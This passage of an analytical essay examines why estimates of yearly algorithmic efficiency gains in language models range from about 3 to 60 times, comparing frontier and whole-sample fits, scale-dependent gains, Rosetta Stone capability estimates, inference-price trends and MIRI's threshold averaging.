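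The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 regression, and it is highly uncertain. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. Changing the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating them by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might have improved how LSTMs scale.

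### Why small and large runs can have different rates

Suppose nobody had improved the transformer after 2017. A university group that always trained models with 10^18 FLOP would have gained efficiency only once, when it switched from LSTMs. A company that increased its compute fivefold each year would have seen its advantage over LSTMs grow by a factor of 5^0.39, or about 1.9, annually. Each rate would be correct for that developer's models, so a sample of mostly small academic models would show slower progress than a sample of the largest models, even if every developer used the best available methods.

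Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies the difference using the earlier version of the Gundlach study. Along the compute frontier, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 3.3 times a year, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it improved 155-fold, or 1.9 times a year, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. The real difference could be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models save a factor of 2 at every scale, while Forethought cites studies in which the saving grows with compute, with estimates of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20.

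The estimated rate also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare one sequence of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers with two older designs. The mixture-of-experts models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

Byrnes concludes that the 8-month halving time from the 2024 regression is mostly an artefact of the method, because it counts the growing benefit of an old invention as new progress. One commenter doubted this because the data after 2018 include transformers of many sizes and dates, so a regression could in principle show that a later model with the same compute was no better. However, the commenter added that compute and date are so closely correlated in practice that the results are very noisy.

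Whether the artefact appears depends on the regression's exponent. Suppose developers scale up transformers fivefold a year and invent nothing. With the transformer's own exponent of 0.093, the regression attributes all of the improvement to compute. The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 instead gives apparent algorithmic progress of 1.9 times a year. An intermediate exponent of 0.08, which might result from fitting both designs together, gives 1.3 times a year. The 2024 study tried separate exponents for transformers, but its data couldn't clearly distinguish between formulas. The artefact could therefore account for part of the estimated rate, but probably not most of it.

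Byrnes also estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to software that uses the hardware better, 5 to learning algorithms and 8 to data. Only the last two reduce the training compute needed. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7 times a year, though Byrnes presents the split as a rough guess. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic progress alone has cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold since 2019, which would be 2.5 times a year.

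Ho accepts that scale matters but does not think it explains everything. A gain of 10 times a year would compound to about a million times over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to attribute to their modest differences in design. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text generated by other models. He also points out that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with gains that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Their study also ends in 2023, so it provides little evidence about the period that MIRI's record lines cover.

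Mertens and colleagues offer a rough comparison by size for more recent models, splitting 122 models from major developers into halves by training compute. From the first period to the last, the estimated efficiency gain was 1.7-fold in the lower half and about 51-fold in the upper half. This difference is consistent with large runs benefiting more, but the lower estimate is very imprecise and the upper one depends heavily on how much performance rises with compute. A tenfold increase in compute improved performance less than half as much in the upper half as in the lower half. If the improvement had been as large as in the lower half, the upper half's estimated efficiency gain would have been 5.4-fold instead of 51-fold. Errors in the compute figures for closed models may have weakened the measured relationship between compute and performance in the upper half.

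The record lines also hint that algorithms help more at scale. High scores require larger runs, so if this is true, the record should fall faster at high thresholds than at low ones. In MIRI's data, the median slope is 1.4 orders of magnitude a year for thresholds from 25 to 45 and 1.1 for those from 5 to 20. But the lines at the higher thresholds are much shorter, and one of them starts with Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute, so they could be steeper even if scale made no difference.

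## How far the rate moves when only the choice of models changes

Barnett quotes published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain that range from 3 to 60 times. Those studies differ in much more than their choice of models. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because the data stay the same while the selection of models changes.

### Two frontiers on one capability scale

For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues placed models on a common capability scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To estimate algorithmic progress, they assumed that capability P depends on training compute C as

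P = k ln C + b

The coefficient k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The remainder, b, measures what they call algorithmic quality. Of two models trained with equal compute, the one with the higher b had better methods or data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the same conversion as in the regressions with a date term gives a yearly efficiency gain of

g = e^(Δb/k)

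The first step was to estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. The next step was to calculate b for every other model and fit its trend over time, using data from 2023 onwards.

Among models with the highest capability at their release, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9). Among models with the highest b at their release, the compute needed fell about 9-fold a year, which corresponds to a rise in b of about 0.37 a year.

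The table gives both rates for each family's own k, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Family used for k | k | Capability frontier | Algorithmic-quality frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) | 8 times (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 4 times (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 30 times (20 to 40) |

Switching frontiers changes the rate by a factor of at most 1.6, while switching families changes it by a factor of 5 on the capability frontier and 7.5 on the other frontier. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are computed from the slope of b over time, with k treated as known. The intervals in the last column are especially narrow, probably because a series of records can only rise and so tends to lie close to a line.

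A little algebra shows why k matters so much. Suppose that capability at the frontier rises by p a year and ln C by h. Then Δb = p − kh, and

ln g = p/k − h

The three rows of the table fit a p of about 0.6 and an h of about 1.7, so compute at the frontier grew roughly fivefold a year. At these growth rates, lowering k by only 10% raises the estimate from about 6 to between 8 and 9 times a year, which is nearly the whole difference between the two frontiers.

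Ho and colleagues suspected that distillation might have caused the low k for Llama 3.1 by making the small models unusually good for their compute. But they knew of no evidence that Meta had distilled those models, so they kept the family in their analysis.

The 6-fold rate describes the most capable models, so it is more useful to a forecaster who wants to know what better methods contributed to those models' gains in capability. By the algebra above, better methods added about 0.30 capability units a year and growing compute added about 0.28. The 9-fold rate describes the best methods in use at any model size. It is closer to what a regulator needs, provided that the methods that work best for small models also work for larger ones.

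The difference may be noise, because it disappears with Llama 2's k and the intervals overlap in every row. If it is real, the most capable models fell behind the best practice of their time by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which could happen if the leading developers increasingly relied on compute to stay ahead.

### Every model on the same scale

Ho and colleagues also estimated k from all models with compute figures, by fitting capability against log compute without a date term. This gave a k of 0.22, and the rate fell to 2.7 times a year on the capability frontier and 3.5 times a year on the algorithmic-quality frontier.

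They warn that this k is too high. Newer models tend to use more compute and better methods, so fitting a line without a date term counts part of the methods' benefit as an effect of compute. Even a weak correlation between compute and date is enough to matter. If models with ten times the compute were only about five months newer on average, that alone would raise k from 0.168 to 0.22.

A third calculation is a true whole-sample estimate. It fits capability to log compute and release date together, and gives a rate of 20 times a year. In this dataset, fitting every model makes progress look more than twice as fast as fitting only the record-setting ones.

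However, most of that difference again comes from k. The date coefficient is 0.37, so a rate of 20 times a year implies a k of about 0.12. Errors in the compute figures may explain this low value. A fair comparison with the frontier estimates uses a k of 0.168 for both. The whole-sample rate would then be 9 times a year if average compute in the sample did not grow, and 6 if it grew as fast as at the frontier. The two frontier estimates span the same range, so the choice of models makes little difference here once k is the same.

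| How k was estimated | k | Models that determine the trend | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama families | 0.168 | Highest capability at release | 6 | 1 to 50 across families |
| Three Llama families | 0.168 | Highest b at release | 9 | 3 to 40 across families |
| Llama families and Qwen 2.5, distilled models included | 0.1625 | Highest capability at release | 5 | 2 to 40 across families |
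| All models, no date term | 0.22 | Highest capability at release | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| All models, no date term | 0.22 | Highest b at release | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| All models, with a date term | about 0.12 (implied) | All models | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| k not needed | – | Least compute within a capability range | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |

The third row includes distilled models, which MIRI objects to leaving out. Including them also let Ho and colleagues add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a k of 0.15. The rate hardly changed, as MIRI acknowledges. This may be because developers often don't disclose distillation, so the main sample may already contain distilled models.

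### The direct check

The last row of the table comes from a method close to MIRI's. Ho and colleagues used capability ranges 0.3 units wide instead of a minimum score, and fitted a line to the records in each range that had at least three.

Ten overlapping ranges gave yearly factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. The two highest come from neighbouring ranges, 1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6, which probably share many models. Without those two, the median drops from 10 to 7.5.

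With a k of 0.168, moving from the top of the 0.3-unit range to the bottom reduces the compute needed about sixfold with no change in methods. Because the procedure selects models with low compute, it tends to favour those near the bottom, which could make the lines too steep.

They also reversed the check by comparing models with about the same compute, meaning within a factor of √2 of a reference budget. Across 19 budgets, the best capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. With a k of 0.168, a rise of 0.4 units a year is equivalent to an 11-fold yearly efficiency gain. With Llama 3.1's k the gain would be 28-fold, and with Llama 2's about 7-fold.

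Ho and colleagues trust the direct check less than their main method because it uses so few data points. MIRI finds this unconvincing because k is based on even fewer, just 12 models. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that the main problem is the wide spread of the direct method's results, not the size of the dataset.

Both criticisms are fair. The sensitivity to k supports MIRI's criticism, and the 200-fold spread across capability ranges supports Shah's. The main method looks steadier, with a spread of 5- to 7.5-fold between families, but it compares only three families, and a fourth could move the average considerably. The direct check at least does not depend on k, and its median is close to the 9-fold rate on the algorithmic-quality frontier.

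### Inference prices

The most direct comparison between frontier models and all models concerns the price of running a model, not the compute used to train it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available prices. Their price data run from April 2024 to October 2025. For each benchmark they fitted

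log(price) = constant + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × date

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main fits use only the frontier, which excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. Additional fits use all models. Both sets include separate fits for open-weights models, because anyone can host those and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them.

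The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). The table shows the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% intervals.

| Benchmark and models | Frontier only | All models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, open and closed | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, open only | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.4) | 3.8 |
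| Mock AIME, open and closed | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) | 1.7 |
| Mock AIME, open only | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2) | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, open and closed | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) | 2.9 |

Frontier prices fell faster in every row. Gundlach and colleagues describe the difference as almost a factor of 2. The five rows share many models, so they are not independent confirmations. The intervals also overlap in each row.

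Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as fast responses or skills these benchmarks don't test, so overall progress may not have been slower. As with wasted training compute, this explains a slower fall in price only if such goals became more common or more expensive to pursue.

The frontier filter can also create part of the difference. An expensive early model usually stays in the sample because it has few predecessors, whereas an equally expensive later model drops out. Suppose that a model that costs $10 to run is released every year, followed by one that costs $1, and that all of them get the same score. The filter keeps the first $10 model and removes every later $10 model. A line fitted to the remaining models slopes downwards even though prices are the same every year.

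The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues divided the yearly fall in price by the effect of hardware improvement, which cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by about 30% a year. For frontier open-weights models, this leaves yearly factors of 3.2 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on the mock AIME, the basis for their headline of about 3 times a year. For all open-weights models, the factors are 0.85 and 1.9. A factor of 0.85 means that running a model with a given score became slightly less efficient, although the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7.

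*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this threefold rate beside two others: the 8-month halving time from the regression on language-model losses, and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three look consistent, but the threefold rate is a frontier estimate for running models, while the halving time is a whole-sample estimate for training them. If the threefold rate had been fitted to all open-weights models instead, it would not have agreed with the other two.

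The choice also affects the work on self-accelerating AI research. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency progress, and his primary one is the open-weights frontier result on GPQA Diamond, which is 1.17 in natural logarithms. In his model, AI research can keep accelerating only if efficiency grows faster than research staff, which he puts at 0.86 a year. The frontier result passes on its own, with a ratio of 1.36. The result for all open-weights models, −0.16, fails clearly. (Pooling softens the effect, and his combined estimate is 0.92, or 2.5 times a year.)

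The rate depended even more on the required score than on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the cheapest models in each range of GPQA Diamond scores separately, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

The definition of cost also changed the rate. MIRI applied its record method to prices per token and found a median fall of 37-fold a year, with a weighted mean of 82-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found falls of only 5- to 12-fold a year on the frontier. The results differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because newer models use many more tokens to answer the same question.

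### A regression and a minimum from the same models

Mertens and colleagues provide a similar comparison for training compute. In their regression, the gain from shared progress is 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year. In the same data, the least compute a major developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least 6-fold a year.

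They also broke down the 50-fold fall, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, into its sources. Using less compute should have lowered the score by 1.4 in log-odds. Shared progress offset 0.7 of that, and the estimated difference in efficiency between Nvidia and Google offset 0.8. These offsets are equivalent to reducing compute by factors of about 8 and 10, which multiply to more than 50 because of rounding and because the later model scored slightly higher. So at least half of the fall, on a logarithmic scale, came from comparing one developer with a more efficient one. Some of Nvidia's advantage may come from the incomplete compute figure for Minitron.

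Selecting better-known developers can also make progress look slower. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the 122 models from ten major developers, their estimate of shared progress over the whole period fell from 7.5-fold to 2.2-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year. The lower estimate is not significantly different from no progress.

### What accounts for the gap between 3 and 60

MIRI's unrounded figure of 57 is 19 times the old estimate of 3, a gap of 1.28 orders of magnitude a year.

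The largest part of the gap that anyone can measure exactly comes from how MIRI combined its thresholds. Using the median, 16, instead of the weighted mean removes 0.55 orders of magnitude, or 43% of the gap, even though the models, dates and scores are the same. An unweighted mean of the same slopes gives 30. The median is also lower than the mean for the ten ranges in the direct check by Ho and colleagues, where the median is 10 and the logarithmic mean is 15.

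That leaves a factor of about 5 between 3 and 16. Fitting frontier models instead of all models probably explains a factor of 1 to 2. The comparison with equal k in the Rosetta Stone data supports the lower end. Mertens and colleagues' data give at least 1.7, and three of the five comparisons of inference prices give between 1.4 and 1.8. None of these comparisons uses MIRI's exact selection of models, so the effect on its estimate could be larger.

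Much of the rest probably comes from training finished models to reason at length, a form of post-training that the regression on losses left out. Epoch AI's list of published estimates includes a gain of roughly 10-fold from early reasoning models on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. Spread over the two and a half years of MIRI's data, a single 10-fold gain contributes a factor of 2.5 a year. The list also includes an informal estimate by Anthropic, given without reasoning, that all post-training improvements together multiply efficiency by 3 each year.

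MIRI's compute figures mostly leave out this later training, and the omission also inflates its rate. The effect is small if MIRI is right that later training usually takes less than 10% of the compute used for initial training. Even if that share had grown from zero to 10% over the period, the omission would add only about 4% to the yearly factor.

The evidence conflicts on whether the period covered changes the rate. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models and covered 2022 to 2025, yet their estimate of 3.5 times a year is close to the 3 times a year estimated from losses between 2012 and 2023. This suggests that newer data and a switch from losses to benchmark scores add little on their own. But when Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, their estimate of growth in frontier capability fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. With the same k and growth in compute, that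 difference would change the efficiency rate by a factor of about 2.2.

Reasoning models could reconcile the two results. Every model that advanced the capability frontier in the Rosetta Stone data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues also found that capability growth roughly doubled after April 2024, but that was several months before the first reasoning models, and their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. MIRI's results are nearly the same when the data start in July 2024, with a median of about 17, but this is a weak test because its lines for thresholds of 25 and above already start in July 2024 or later.

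The estimated rate also depends on the benchmark or index. MIRI's median of 16 and the direct check's median of 10 come from similar methods and periods but different capability scales. For inference prices, the frontier rate on the mock AIME is 2.2 times the rate on GPQA Diamond, but the two rates are almost equal for open-weights models alone.

| What changes | Effect on the yearly factor | Basis |
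|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean instead of median | 3.5 times | Exact, from the same slopes |
| Frontier models instead of all models | About 1 to 2 times | Comparisons within three studies, one of them on inference prices |
| Including reasoning models | About 2.5 times | A single 10-fold gain spread over 2.5 years |
| Recent benchmark scores instead of older losses, without reasoning models | About 1.2 times | Mertens and colleagues compared with the regression on losses |
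| One capability index or benchmark instead of another | About 1 to 2.2 times | MIRI, Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues |

Multiplying the first four rows gives between 10 and 21, compared with the 19 needed to explain the gap. The match is partly luck, because the effects come from different datasets and overlap, and each row except the first could be wrong by a factor of 2. Still, the rows suggest that the choice of models accounts for less of the gap than the way MIRI averaged its thresholds.

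Estimates published in 2026 still differ for these reasons. The range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a 2024 study that predates reasoning models, while Anson Ho's best guess of 10 counts all stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists its publications through September 2026, has nothing published since these estimates whose title indicates a new estimate of the rate.
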